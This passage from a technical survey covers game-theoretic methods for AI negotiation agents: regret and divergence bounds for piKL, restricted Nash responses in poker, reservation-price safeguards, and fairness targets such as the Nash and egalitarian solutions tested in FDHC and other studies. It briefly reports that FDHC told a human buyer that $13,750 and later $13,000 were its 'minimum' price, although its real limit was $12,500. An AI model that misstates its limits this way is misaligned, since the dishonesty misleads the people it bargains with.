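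Jacob and colleagues proved that a player who uses piKL has low regret in the modified game, whatever the other players do. Total regret grows only as fast as the logarithm of T, the number of search rounds, so average regret shrinks toward zero. Bakhtin and colleagues proved a similar result for every lambda in DiL-piKL's list, without having to limit how strongly the algorithm may react in its first rounds, as the earlier proof did. Their bound on average regret shrinks roughly in proportion to log T / (λT), so a heavier penalty makes learning faster. If lambda is tiny, a suitable setting gives a bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T instead.

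These bounds are loose for searches as short as those in Diplomacy. With 30 candidate actions, 512 rounds, a lambda of 0.001 and scores between 0 and 1, the better bound is roughly 0.1, or ten percentage points of the final score. At that lambda, human habit affects the choice between two orders only when their scores differ by a fraction of a percentage point. The search may well detect such small differences in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

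Low regret also ensures that the agent does about as well as imitation or better, at least within the search. The agent can always copy the anchor policy without penalty, so its average reward must be at least what the anchor policy would have earned against the same moves by the other players, minus the small regret.

But those moves are simulated. In the earlier $10 example, the agent that expected people to accept every offer beat imitation in the search, but with real responders it would have earned only about half as much as imitation.

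The same comparison limits how far the agent can move from the anchor. Once regret is negligible, the agent's policy π does at least as well in the modified game as the anchor policy τ:

u(π) − λ KL(π ‖ τ) ≥ u(τ).

If rewards range over at most D, then u(π) can exceed u(τ) by at most D, and so

KL(π ‖ τ) ≤ D / λ.

If an agent can gain at most $10 by departing from human play and is penalized $5 per nat of divergence, it will move at most 2 nats away.

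### Where the proofs need a zero-sum game

When two players use piKL in a zero-sum game, their average policies approach a Nash equilibrium of the modified game. Jacob and colleagues prove this by adding the two players' average regrets. The rewards cancel, leaving only the penalties, and an average policy's penalty is never larger than the average penalty over the rounds. So if the total regret is small, neither player can gain much by switching from its average policy.

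In a general-sum game the players' rewards don't cancel out, and their average policies can earn much less than the players earned during the search. This happened in the demand game when the two players alternated between opposite splits.

The last result in the table concerns the policies in individual rounds, which may never converge without a penalty. Bakhtin and colleagues proved that in a two-player zero-sum game, DiL-piKL's policies in individual rounds converge to the modified game's only equilibrium. At that equilibrium, each simulated player has the best policy for its own lambda against the average of the opponent's possible policies. The expected distance to the equilibrium shrinks roughly in proportion to log T / (λT).

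### The price of the penalty

An equilibrium of the modified game is usually not an equilibrium of the original one, because the penalty discourages some profitable actions. A short calculation shows how much a player can lose this way. Suppose a player uses policy π at an equilibrium of the modified game and considers switching to π′. Since the switch cannot pay in the modified game,

u(π′) − λ KL(π′ ‖ τ) ≤ u(π) − λ KL(π ‖ τ).

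KL divergence is never negative, so dropping the last term and rearranging gives

u(π′) − u(π) ≤ λ KL(π′ ‖ τ) ≤ λ log(1/τₘᵢₙ),

where τₘᵢₙ is the smallest probability that the anchor gives to any action. The last step holds because the policy farthest from the anchor is the one that always takes the rarest action. No player can therefore gain more than λ log(1/τₘᵢₙ) in reward by changing its own policy alone.

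Jacob and colleagues use this argument to show that piKL finds an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original zero-sum game. The argument also bounds exploitability in that game, since an opponent can push a player's payoff below the value of the game by at most the sum of the two players' limits.

The calculation does not require a zero-sum game, so it also applies to bargaining. But it assumes an equilibrium of the modified game, and no theorem guarantees that piKL finds one in a general-sum game. Low regret guarantees only an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than about λ log(1/τₘᵢₙ) by committing in advance to one fixed action.

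A modified game can also have several equilibria. Suppose that a seller and a buyer divide $1,000, each can demand only $600 or $400, and the anchor gives both demands a probability of one half. With a lambda of $100, one equilibrium has the seller demanding $600 in 85% of negotiations and the buyer in 4%. The seller earns $548 on average and the buyer $387. In a second equilibrium the roles are reversed, and in a third each demands $600 in 40% of negotiations. If a seller from the first equilibrium meets a buyer from the second, both demand $600 in 72% of negotiations, and each earns only $136 on average.

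Raising the penalty to a lambda of $200 leaves only one equilibrium, in which each player demands $600 in 43% of games. But each then earns an average of $375, less than either player earned in the first equilibrium.

An informative anchor works better. Suppose that, in the human records, sellers demand $600 in 80% of cases and buyers do so in 10%. Even with a lambda of $100, only one equilibrium remains, and it follows the human convention. The seller demands $600 with 97% probability, and the buyer almost never does. The anchor can therefore determine which equilibrium the players reach, although this depends on the game and on lambda.

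### Can an agent be provably human-like and provably strong?

Raising λ tightens the distance limit, D/λ, but loosens the limit on the missed gain, λ log(1/τₘᵢₙ). A designer might hope that an intermediate λ makes both limits useful.

Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 10 and the smallest anchor probability is 0.05. Since log(1/0.05) is about 3, no policy can be more than 3 nats from the anchor. With a lambda of 5, the distance limit is 2 nats, which rules out some policies, but the limit on the missed gain is 15, and no player could miss more than 10 anyway. With a lambda of 1, the missed gain is at most 3, but the distance limit is 10 nats, which rules out no policies.

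At most one of the two limits is informative at any lambda. Jacob and colleagues write β for the largest value of log(1/τ(a)) over all actions, which equals log(1/τₘᵢₙ). It is the greatest possible distance from the anchor, and it also multiplies lambda in their equilibrium theorem. The distance limit is informative only if D/λ is less than β, which means that λβ is greater than D, but the limit on the missed gain is informative only if λβ is less than D. In this example, the limit on the missed gain can be informative only when lambda is below about 3.3, and the distance limit only when lambda is above that.

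The limits are also far from the actual results. The table uses the $10 example again, with a proposer who can keep $5, $6 or $9 and a responder who accepts every offer. The missed gain is the $9 the agent could have kept minus its average income.

| Lambda | Limit on distance (nats) | Actual distance (nats) | Limit on missed gain | Actual missed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.32 | $3.00 | $1.23 |
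| 3 | 3.3 | 0.08 | $8.99 | $3.02 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.02 | $14.98 | $3.23 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.005 | $29.96 | $3.35 |

A sharper distance limit is available at an equilibrium of the modified game, though Jacob and colleagues don't derive it. The distance grows as lambda falls, at a rate that depends on the variance of the actions' payoffs. That variance is at most D²/4, and adding up the growth gives

KL(π ‖ τ) ≤ D² / (8λ²).

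With this limit, both guarantees are informative for lambdas between about 2.0 and 3.3. At a lambda of 2.5, for example, the agent is at most 2 nats from the anchor and misses out on at most $7.50, which is still a weak guarantee when the whole sum is $10.

The limits don't help in Diplomacy either. Suppose the rarest candidate order has an anchor probability of 1 in 10,000, which makes β about 9.2. With a lambda of 0.1, the basic distance limit is 10 nats and the sharper one is 12.5, both above the largest possible distance, 9.2. The limit on the missed gain is 0.92, on a score that can't exceed 1. Yet at this setting, Jacob and colleagues' agent was about as human-like as the imitation policy and clearly stronger. The evidence that a moderate lambda gives an agent that is both strong and human-like therefore comes from experiments.

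The theorems also take the candidate actions and their values as given, so they don't cover good orders missing from the candidates or errors in the value network's estimates. If the anchor gives an action zero probability, β is infinite, and the limit on the missed gain disappears.

### Exploiting a model without trusting it completely

Diplodocus plays close to a best response to human-like players, and a best response can be risky even in a zero-sum game.

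The earlier game between an attacker and a defender shows why. Suppose that recorded defenders protected the north 90% of the time. An attacker who relies on the records always goes south and gains 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6. But a defender who notices this will protect the south, and the attacker then loses 3 points every time. A compromise is possible:

| Probability of attacking north | Average gain against recorded defenders | Average gain in the worst case |
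|---|---|---|
| 4/7 (equilibrium) | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| 1/2 | −0.05 | −0.50 |
| 0 (best response) | 0.60 | −3.00 |

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, introduced a method for finding such compromises in large games. The agent assumes that its opponent follows a model m with probability p and otherwise does whatever hurts the agent most. In a zero-sum game, this amounts to choosing the policy π that maximizes

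p · u(π, m) + (1 − p) · min u(π, σ),

where the minimum runs over all opponent policies σ. The solution is a restricted Nash response. It is an equilibrium policy when p is 0 and a best response to the model when p is 1.

Exploitability here is the value of the game minus the agent's average payoff in the worst case. Johanson and colleagues proved that no policy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model than the restricted Nash response does. If one did, it would earn more against the model and at least as much in the worst case, so the restricted Nash response wouldn't have maximized the weighted sum of the two.

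In the small game above, the result jumps from the equilibrium to the best response when p passes 0.79. In poker the change is gradual, and Johanson and colleagues found that giving up a little profit against the model made their policies much less exploitable. A simpler method is to flip a coin before each game to choose between the equilibrium and the best response, but this reduces exploitability only in proportion to the profit given up.

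The researchers tested the method in two-player limit Texas Hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed. The figures below are thousandths of a small bet won per hand, and a player who always folds loses 750. For each opponent, they built a model from observed hands, typically 5 million, and computed a best response and a restricted response. They chose p so that the restricted response had an exploitability of about 100 in the simplified poker game used for the calculation. The averages cover the same eight programs in every row.

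| Modeled opponent | Best response: against that opponent | Best response: average | Restricted response: against that opponent | Restricted response: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1239 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 |

A60 was a very weak program, but it beat every best response except the one designed for it. The restricted responses gave up much of the profit against A60 and A80 in return for decent results against the others. A near-equilibrium program with no opponent model averaged 56, so the restricted responses were not always better overall. They did better mainly against the opponents they had modeled, since the near-equilibrium program won only 93 from A60 and 41 from A80.

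The restricted response also lost less of its winnings when the opponent changed slightly. S1239 and S1399 were nearly identical programs. Against S1239, a best response designed for S1399 won 75, while one designed for S1239 won 106. The restricted responses won 105 and 111, respectively. A negotiation agent faces a similar problem if this year's buyers differ slightly from those in last year's records.

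### When some situations are rare in the data

Using a single p means trusting every part of the model equally. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, showed that this fails when the model is built from few observations. They tested the method on Orange, a slightly overaggressive poker program. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, increasing p made the restricted response more exploitable and less profitable against Orange. The model had no data for many situations, so it defaulted to predicting that Orange would call (match the last bet).

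Their solution is to give each situation its own probability of following the model. If n is the number of times the agent has observed the opponent there, one version uses

c(n) = c_max · n / (n + s).

The designer chooses c_max, the highest confidence allowed, and s, which determines how quickly confidence grows. With c_max = 1 and s = 1, confidence is 0 with no observations, 0.5 after one and 0.9 after nine. Whenever c_max = 1, this version also has a Bayesian interpretation, in which it gives the best worst-case result over a set of priors that each count for at most s observations. Another version increases confidence linearly up to ten observations.

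The new responses remained useful with any amount of data, although 100 or 1,000 games improved the profit very little. To build a good model, the older method needed games against Probe, a program that never folds and so leads its opponent into many different situations. The new method also benefited from games that Orange played against itself, which were useless to the older one. Records of people bargaining with each other resemble those self-play games because they contain few extreme demands and therefore few responses to them.

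In an earlier example, four recorded sellers had demanded $800 of a $1,000 surplus, and three of them got it. Under the straight-line rule, four observations give a confidence of 0.4. If the agent gives the remaining 0.6 of the weight to refusal, its estimated acceptance rate falls from 75% to 30% (0.4 × 0.75). The $800 demand is then worth $240 on average, compared with $470 for demanding half.

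This works only if the agent assumes refusal where it lacks data. A self-interested opponent and a hostile one behave the same way in poker, where whatever is best for the opponent is worst for the agent, but not in bargaining. If the agent instead assumes that the buyer cares only about money where it lacks data, it expects the buyer to accept. Its estimated acceptance rate for the $800 demand then rises to 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6, or 90%. A $999 demand that nobody has ever made looks even better, because the agent has no data on it and so expects certain acceptance.

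A designer who applies these methods to bargaining therefore has to choose between modelling the partner as hostile, which is safe but may be too pessimistic, and modelling the partner as self-interested, which can make the agent reckless. The proof of safety also guarantees little in bargaining, because a hostile partner can refuse every offer.

### What a negotiator would want guaranteed

The owner of a negotiation agent cares more that it never sells below the reservation price than that it stays close to human play. A simple rule can enforce this under any training method by blocking every offer or acceptance below that price. In piKL, a designer can set the anchor probability of forbidden actions to zero, and the formula will then never choose them. The theorems still apply to the game without those actions.

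The rule is useful for an agent like CHAI, the Craigslist seller, which could consider prices for the Honda far below what the dealer would pay. The rule has to be in the program that sends offers, because a language model may not follow an instruction. It should also cover prices mentioned in conversation, since a buyer may treat "I could do $12,300" as an offer. If the deal has several issues, the program has to compare the value of the whole package with that of the fallback option.

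The reservation price must come from outside the conversation. Otherwise a buyer could claim that the dealer has closed for the day, and the agent might lower its limit without breaking the rule. Even with a correct limit, the guarantee is weak, because an agent that refuses every offer also satisfies it.

An owner might also want a deal whenever one is possible. No rule for one side can ensure this, because the other side may refuse, and neither knows the other's reservation price. Even good bargainers can miss such deals. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a self-interested buyer and seller whose private values are independent and come from overlapping ranges. In 1983, they proved that if both parties can walk away and nobody else contributes money, no procedure leads the two to trade in every case where both could gain.

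The agent can still keep one part of the guarantee, that its own last refusal never destroys a possible deal, by accepting any final offer above its reservation price. This rule saves the most deals, but it also exposes the seller to the largest loss of surplus, because a buyer who discovers it can wait until the end and offer $12,501 for the Honda.

To protect against such a partner, the seller needs a higher minimum. If the seller never accepts less than $13,000, even the most skillful buyer can take at most $500 of the $1,000 surplus. But the seller then loses every buyer whose limit is between $12,500 and $13,000. How high to set the minimum depends on how many buyers are in that range, which has to be estimated from data.

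Other rules can stop particular tricks with little downside. If the agent refuses any offer equal to or lower than one it has already rejected, a buyer gains nothing by repeating an offer. In the earlier $12,700 example, this rule cuts the chance that the agent gives in from 67% to 20%. A company can also limit its total losses, for example by letting the agent give up to $2,000 a month in discounts below a target price and then making it hold that price until the month ends.

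No such rule can ensure that the agent earns nearly as much as possible from the people it meets. That depends on how well it predicts their responses. Suppose it makes one final offer, and its estimate of each offer's average income is wrong by at most e. The error can make the best offer look worse by e and the agent's own choice look better by e. The agent's shortfall with real people is then at most

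λ log(1/τₘᵢₙ) + 2e.

With a $1,000 surplus, a lambda of $50 and a smallest anchor probability of 0.05, the first term is $150. If the estimated acceptance rates are within 10 percentage points of the true ones, e is at most $100 and the whole limit is $350. Reaching that accuracy with 95% confidence for each offer takes about 100 observed responses per offer. The limit also assumes that people keep responding as they did when the data were collected, but regular customers may change their responses once they learn how the agent bargains.

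## Can a fairness target take the place of human data?

Nobody can predict how much an agent will earn from real people without knowing which offers those people accept. A designer without this data could assume that people accept fair offers and train the agent to aim for them. Economists have defined fair deals precisely enough for a program to compute them, and two research groups have built negotiation agents that use these definitions.

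### Two definitions of a fair deal

Write x₁ and x₂ for the payoffs that a deal gives to the two parties, and d₁ and d₂ for their disagreement payoffs. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed the deal that maximizes the product of the two gains:

(x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂).

This deal is the Nash bargaining solution. The egalitarian bargaining solution, which the economist Ehud Kalai introduced in 1977, is the deal that maximizes the smaller gain:

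min(x₁ − d₁, x₂ − d₂).

In the sale of the Honda, both solutions give a price of $13,000, at which each side gains $500 and the product of the gains is 250,000. At $13,200 the gains are $700 and $300, so the product falls to 210,000 and the smaller gain falls to $300. Nash showed that his solution always gives both sides the same profit if they can pay each other in money and value every extra dollar equally.

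The two solutions can differ when people barter. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack have no money and exchange goods.

| Item | Owner | Value to Bill | Value to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

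In the Nash solution, Bill gives Jack the book, whip, ball and bat in return for the pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 points and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill also hands over the box, the gains are 8 and 6. The product drops to 48, but the smaller gain rises from 5 to 6, and no other exchange raises it further. If they can use a lottery, they can make their average gains equal by changing Nash's deal so that Jack keeps the knife with probability 7/8. Each then gains 6.75 points on average.

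Each solution follows from a short list of axioms, which Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets out with proofs. The Nash solution is the only one with these four properties:

- Pareto optimality: no other deal makes one party better off without hurting the other.
- Symmetry: parties in identical positions get the same payoff.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one party's points by a constant doesn't change the deal.
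- Contraction independence: if some other deals become impossible, the chosen deal stays the same.

The egalitarian solution is the only one that combines symmetry with a slightly weaker form of Pareto optimality and two further properties. The first is that adding a constant to all of one party's payoffs, including the disagreement payoff, doesn't change the deal. The second, strong monotonicity, is that new opportunities never make anyone worse off.

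The egalitarian solution isn't scale invariant. Doubling all of Jack's values doesn't change his preferences, but Nash's deal then gives gains of 12 and 10, and the deal with the box gives 8 and 12. Nash's deal still has the larger product, but it now also has the larger minimum, so the egalitarian solution changes. An agent with an egalitarian target therefore needs payoffs that are comparable between people, such as dollars.

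The Nash solution lacks strong monotonicity. Suppose the only possible deal gives two people 6 points each, and then a deal that gives the first person 15 and the second person 4 becomes possible. The product of their points rises from 36 to 60, so the Nash solution moves to the new deal and the second person loses 2 points. The egalitarian solution stays at 6 points each.

Either solution would help with the problem of too many equilibria in self-play. In the demand game over $1,000, almost any exact split can be an equilibrium, but both solutions give each party $500. But Nash assumed that each party fully knows the other's preferences, whereas a negotiation agent has to guess them.

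### A growing population of partners

In *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Lanctot and colleagues trained agents for Deal or No Deal without imitating anyone. They took the items and private values from the existing collection of games, but no dialogues. Their training method builds a population of policies:

1. Each side starts with a single policy, such as one that moves at random.
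2. The program plays every policy of one side against every policy of the other and records the average payoffs in a table.
3. It uses the table to choose a mixture of the policies.
4. For each side, it trains a new policy that is an approximate best response to the other side's mixture.
5. It adds the new policies to the population and returns to the second step.

Fictitious co-play takes its training partners from separate self-play runs, whereas here each new policy is a response to the earlier ones. The population therefore comes to include responses to responses.

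To find a best response, the agent searches ahead before each move. It doesn't know what the items are worth to its partner, so a neural network learns to estimate those values from training games in which the true ones are available. Each simulation in the search draws a set of values from this network and a partner from the mixture, then plays the negotiation forward. After 300 simulations, the agent makes the move that the search tried most often.

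The agent also updates the probability it assigns to each partner policy. Suppose half the partners in the mixture are stubborn and half are flexible. If a stubborn partner would make the latest offer 60% of the time and a flexible one 10% of the time, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the partner is stubborn from 50% to 86%.

In tests against programs, the network's guesses at first helped no more than random values, but later led to about as much reward as knowing the true values.

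A designer can add fairness to this method in two places, one of which is the choice of mixture. Suppose that the sellers and buyers in the population each demand either $600 or $400 of a $1,000 surplus. A pair that demands $600 and $400 has a Nash product of 240,000. If the seller gets $600 in half of the pairs and the buyer gets $600 in the other half, each side averages $500. The product is then 250,000, the highest possible, so this is the Nash mixture.

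A fair mixture of partners doesn't by itself produce fair demands, though. A new seller trained against this mixture meets buyers who demand $600 half the time and $400 the other half. On average, the seller earns $300 by demanding $600 and $250 by demanding $500. Demanding $400 earns $400 every time, so the seller learns to demand that.

Li and colleagues tested Nash mixtures in Colored Trails, a game in which two players each offer a trade of colored chips to a third, who can accept one. They measured how far the results were from Pareto-optimal. Five of their six best rules for choosing the mixture, including the best one, used the Nash product.

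A fairness target can also go in the value that the search maximizes. This value is normally the agent's own points, but it can be the product of both players' points instead. A 10–4 division then counts as 40 and an 8–6 division as 48, so the agent prefers the more equal division even though the agent gets fewer points from it.

### Who pays for fairness?

The researchers trained more than 100 agents with this method and ran a tournament among them. They then picked four to play with people: the two that did best for themselves, the one with the highest joint payoffs ("Coop") and the one with the smallest payoff differences ("Fair"). Coop and Fair both used the Nash product in their search, but neither used a Nash mixture. The fifth agent learned by ordinary self-play.

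In the test, 129 people each played one game with every agent, and another 217 people played among themselves. Everyone earned 10 cents per point. Players made offers by choosing numbers of items from menus, without any chat. If they hadn't reached a deal after ten moves, the game ended without one.

| Partner | Partner's points | Person's points | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 6.50 | 5.86 | 6.18 |
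| Competitive 1 | 5.49 | 5.14 | 5.30 |
| Competitive 2 | 5.54 | 6.00 | 5.76 |
| Coop | 6.17 | 6.71 | 6.44 |
| Fair | 5.98 | 7.39 | 6.69 |
| Another person | 6.93 | 6.93 | 6.93 |

The owner of the Fair agent would have earned 0.52 points less per game than the owner of the self-play agent, while the people negotiating with the Fair agent earned 1.53 points more. The owner's loss could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely. The people's gain is much more certain, because their intervals don't overlap.

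The Fair agent also split points with people less evenly than any other agent. It finished 1.41 points behind them on average, while the self-play agent finished 0.64 ahead. The researchers had chosen the Fair agent for its results with other programs, and two copies of it average 6.52 points each when they negotiate with each other. It did worse against the two competitive agents, earning 4.43 and 4.19 points while they earned 6.70 and 6.86. Maximizing the product works well when both negotiators do it, but a partner that maximizes only its own points can take most of the benefit.

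The agent trained with ordinary self-play earned more with people than with a copy of itself (6.50 points against 4.85), the opposite of what happened in Hanabi. One likely reason is that an offer on a menu has only one meaning, so players can't misunderstand each other's signals. People were also more accommodating than the agent's copy. But this was a single agent that the researchers had selected from many self-play runs for its good results, so a typical run might do worse.

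Players reached a deal in 96.2% of the 547 games with agents and 99.8% of the 483 games between people. These rates exclude games that hit the two-minute time limit, which happened in 15.2% of games with agents and 6.3% of games between people. Counting those games as failures lowers the rates to about 82% and 94%. The agents' built-in delay, which averaged ten seconds before each move, probably caused some of the time-outs. Li and colleagues report only one deal rate for all five agents, so the study doesn't show whether people accepted the Fair agent's offers more often than the other agents'.

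### FDHC: aiming for the even split

Shea and Yu built a fairness target into an agent that negotiates in English. They call their method FDHC, for "Fairness-Driven Human-Compatible", and tested it mainly as the seller of the Honda. On each turn, the program takes these steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the buyer's message and extracts the price.
2. The program estimates the surplus and computes its egalitarian division.
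3. GPT-3.5, an older language model, suggests five possible offers.
4. A search looks several offers ahead, using a value network to score the resulting positions.
5. GPT-3.5 writes a message with the best offer.

Limiting the search to the language model's suggestions keeps the agent from haggling over cents. The method needs no recorded negotiations for the exercise, although GPT-3.5 was trained on human text.

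Training the value network took 200 simulated games and about an hour on one graphics card. The simulated players used the search for half of their moves and played a single suggestion from GPT-3.5 for the other half. Shea and Yu considered training complete when every simulated game ended in an even split.

The reward depends on m, the smaller of the two sides' gains over their disagreement payoffs. The agent receives m if its share is at least the egalitarian one, and −m otherwise. The table shows the reward for a $1,000 surplus and a disagreement payoff of $100 for each side.

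| Seller's share | Buyer's share | Seller's reward |
|---|---|---|
| $900 | $100 | 0 |
| $600 | $400 | 300 |
| $500 | $500 | 400 |
| $499 | $501 | −399 |
| $300 | $700 | −200 |
| $100 | $900 | 0 |

The reward is highest at the even split, as intended. Above it, the agent loses reward for taking too much. Below it, however, the agent gets the lowest reward for giving up one dollar too many and a higher one for conceding almost everything. If the agent can't get half, this reward pushes it toward a worse deal for its owner. Using the seller's share minus $500 as the reward below the even split would remove the problem.

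In a real negotiation, the agent doesn't know the buyer's limit, so it updates its estimate of the surplus as offers come in. The first estimate comes from the price range in the car's description. After each stage, the new estimate is the gap between the agent's latest price and the buyer's offer, ignoring any part of the gap below $12,500. A low offer therefore moves the "fair" price in the buyer's favor. If the agent is asking $13,500 and the buyer offers $12,700, the estimate is $800 and the new target is $13,100. If the buyer offers only $12,000, the target is $13,000.

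### How FDHC did in tests

In 100 simulated negotiations with a GPT-4 buyer, FDHC sold the car for $13,062 on average. The gap between the two sides' gains averaged $120, a fairness score of −0.12, though more than half of the deals split the gains equally. A version without the search scored −0.36, so the fairness target alone didn't produce the −0.12 score. When FDHC played the buyer, it scored −0.07.

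Shea and Yu also tried to exploit the agent with "stingy" buyers, programs set to keep between 50% and 80% of the surplus. The average fairness score stayed between −0.09 and −0.15. But these buyers recalculated the surplus on every turn, which raised the price they would accept. With a range from $11,000 to $13,500, a buyer set to keep 80% will pay at most $11,500. The next range starts at $11,500, so the limit rises to $11,900. If this continues, the limit will pass $13,000 by the eighth turn. The test doesn't show how the agent performs against a buyer whose limit stays fixed.

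At the end of the last stage in FDHC's schedule, the agent offers the car for $12,600 and repeats this offer until the buyer agrees or leaves. A buyer who knows this can wait and take $900 of the $1,000 surplus.

For the test with people, 30 participants each bought the car once from FDHC and once from a GPT-4 seller with simple instructions.

| Seller | Average price | Fairness | Quality as a negotiator (1–5) | Human-likeness (1–5) |
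|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $12,702 | −0.61 | 3.97 | 3.97 |
| FDHC | $13,032 | −0.30 | 4.10 | 3.93 |

FDHC's deals were significantly more equal. The owner also gained more from them, $532 per sale compared with $202 for GPT-4, because GPT-4 gave in so easily. A tougher seller could earn the owner more than FDHC. In the simulations, a GPT-4 seller with feedback from a practice negotiation averaged $13,242, $180 more than FDHC. The difference in the quality ratings could be due to chance, so the test doesn't establish that people thought FDHC negotiated better.

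These figures exclude several kinds of failure. Shea and Yu removed conversations in which FDHC misread a price or stated the wrong one, including every case where it agreed to sell below $12,500. They also removed GPT-4's sales below that price. An owner would have to bear such losses, so the results describe the bargaining method, not the whole program.

Every conversation removed because a person had walked away from a profitable deal was with GPT-4. This suggests that nobody in the test walked away from the fairer seller, so the exclusion may hide an advantage of FDHC. But nobody can calculate either agent's true deal rate without knowing how many conversations were removed.

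A fair price also doesn't ensure that the agent negotiates honestly. In one conversation, FDHC called $13,750 "the minimum price I can offer" and later said the same of $13,000, although its real limit was $12,500. The fairness target applies to the price but not to the arguments for it, which GPT-3.5 generates.

### What FDHC's theorems guarantee

Shea and Yu's first theorem is that FDHC can ensure a Nash equilibrium outcome if both sides know the number of turns. On its last turn, the agent accepts the buyer's latest offer if it beats the agent's disagreement payoff, and otherwise concedes the whole surplus. The agent and the buyer therefore reach a deal whenever one is possible. Any deal on a price divides the surplus exactly, so it is an equilibrium of the demand game.

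This guarantee is weak, as Shea and Yu recognize, because a 90–10 split satisfies it just as an even split does. It also covers only the final division, not the policies that led to it. Suppose a buyer agrees to $13,000 halfway through. If the buyer knows when the last turn comes and what the agent will do then, the buyer could have paid less by waiting. The buyer's policy then isn't a best response, so the two policies don't form an equilibrium of the whole negotiation.

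The proof doesn't carry over directly to deals with several issues either. In Deal or No Deal, two people can agree on a division that is worse for both than another one, so reaching a deal doesn't mean they have divided all the available value.

The second theorem gives a stronger guarantee, that the expected result is the egalitarian solution. It assumes that the other party aims for a deal that satisfies symmetry, weak Pareto optimality and strong monotonicity. But only the egalitarian solution has these properties, so the theorem in effect assumes a partner who already wants the same deal as the agent.

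It also assumes that both sides have unbiased estimates of the surplus, meaning ones that are right on average. Even then, the proof shows only that the parties aim for an even split on average, and in the demand game they can fail to get it. Suppose the true surplus is $1,000, and each side independently estimates it as $800 or $1,200 with equal probability and demands half. The average demand is $500. But a quarter of the time both demand $600 and the deal fails, and another quarter of the time both demand $400 and leave $200 unclaimed. If a failed deal pays nothing, each side earns only $350 on average.

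Shea and Yu also cite procedures that would give negotiators a reason to choose the egalitarian deal. One relies on an arbitrator, which a car buyer and seller don't have. When two demands conflict, the arbitrator restricts the party that asked for more, and the only equilibrium is for both parties to ask for the egalitarian share.

### Do people agree on what is fair?

A fairness target can replace human data only if people share it. Many do when the negotiation is over a simple sum of money. Responders in the ultimatum game accepted half far more often than slightly less than half. Outside such cases, experiments have not consistently supported any one of the bargaining solutions.

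Fair offers can fail because people don't know each other's values. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 216 people trade colored chips in groups of three, and ran the same games with groups of language models and groups of programs that updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Each player privately valued most colors at between $0.10 and $1.00 per chip. People made offers that followed fairness norms, while language models made more generous offers. People rejected each other's offers more often than language models did, but in the medium-sized game they still achieved about as much of the possible gain (59%, compared with 62% for language models).

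Suppose one player values a blue chip at $0.20 and guesses that the other values it at $0.90. The first player offers to sell it for $0.55, which would split the gain evenly if the guess were right. If the other player actually values the chip at $0.40, that player will refuse, even though both would have gained at a price of $0.30.

The Bayesian programs in the same study made self-interested proposals that often failed, yet they achieved 74–80% of the possible gain, the most of any group. Their partners were copies that would accept any profitable trade. Qian and colleagues didn't mix the groups, so the result doesn't show that people would accept such proposals.

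Fairness also depends on whether it is measured in items or payoffs. Suppose two people share two books and two hats, and one values only the books and the other only the hats. Giving each person one of each divides the items equally, but both would get twice as much if one took the books and the other took the hats. The Nash and egalitarian solutions both give this second division because they are calculated from payoffs.

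Language models often miss such opportunities. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, had pairs of models divide resources that each needed for private projects. A single model with full information could solve every scenario. Pairs of the same model found the best joint result in only a third of rounds when their goals conflicted most, and in 70% when their goals were fully compatible. The researchers identified four causes, one of which was that the models tended to divide resources equally when an unequal division would have earned more.

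People may also disagree about whether bargaining power should count. If the dealer offered $13,000 for the Honda instead of $12,500, the seller would have a better alternative, and the price under both bargaining solutions would rise from $13,000 to $13,250. A buyer who doesn't know about the dealer's offer may see only a higher price. In wage negotiations, the same calculation gives less to a worker with no other job to go to, which many people would call unfair.

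Kıbrıs explains that the Nash solution also favors the party who minds risk less. Suppose the seller's satisfaction grows by the same amount with each dollar, while the buyer's grows with the square root of the dollars gained, so that the buyer prefers a certain gain to a gamble. The Nash price is then $13,167, and the buyer gets only a third of the surplus. Buyers could avoid this by hiding their caution. If both parties pretend to be indifferent to risk, they split the surplus evenly again.

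A weighted version of the Nash solution allows for unequal power by maximizing

(x₁ − d₁)ᵖ (x₂ − d₂)¹⁻ᵖ.

With p = 0.5, the formula gives the ordinary Nash solution. With p = 0.7, the seller of the Honda receives $700 of the surplus. A designer can justify any division of the money by choosing p, so the formula doesn't help until someone finds out which values of p people accept.

All these solutions depend only on payoffs, so they ignore need and effort. Kıbrıs notes that critics object to this reliance on payoffs alone. Suppose two freelancers earn a joint fee of $1,000, one of them worked 30 of the 40 hours, and neither gets paid until they agree on a division. Both the Nash and the egalitarian solution give each $500. Many people would instead give $750 to the one who worked 30 hours.

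A designer could program both rules and use a little data to find out which one applies, much as the simulated drivers learned which side of the road to use from only a few observations. But the freelancer who worked 30 hours has a reason to argue for payment by the hour, and the other for equal shares, so their demands alone don't reveal a shared idea of fairness. The designer would also need to know which offers each of them refuses.

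## Do language models supply the human prior on their own?

A language model may give designers a first estimate of which offers people refuse. It learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human writing, which includes haggling, salary advice and complaints about bad deals. It therefore starts with a human prior, meaning an initial estimate of what a person would say or do next.

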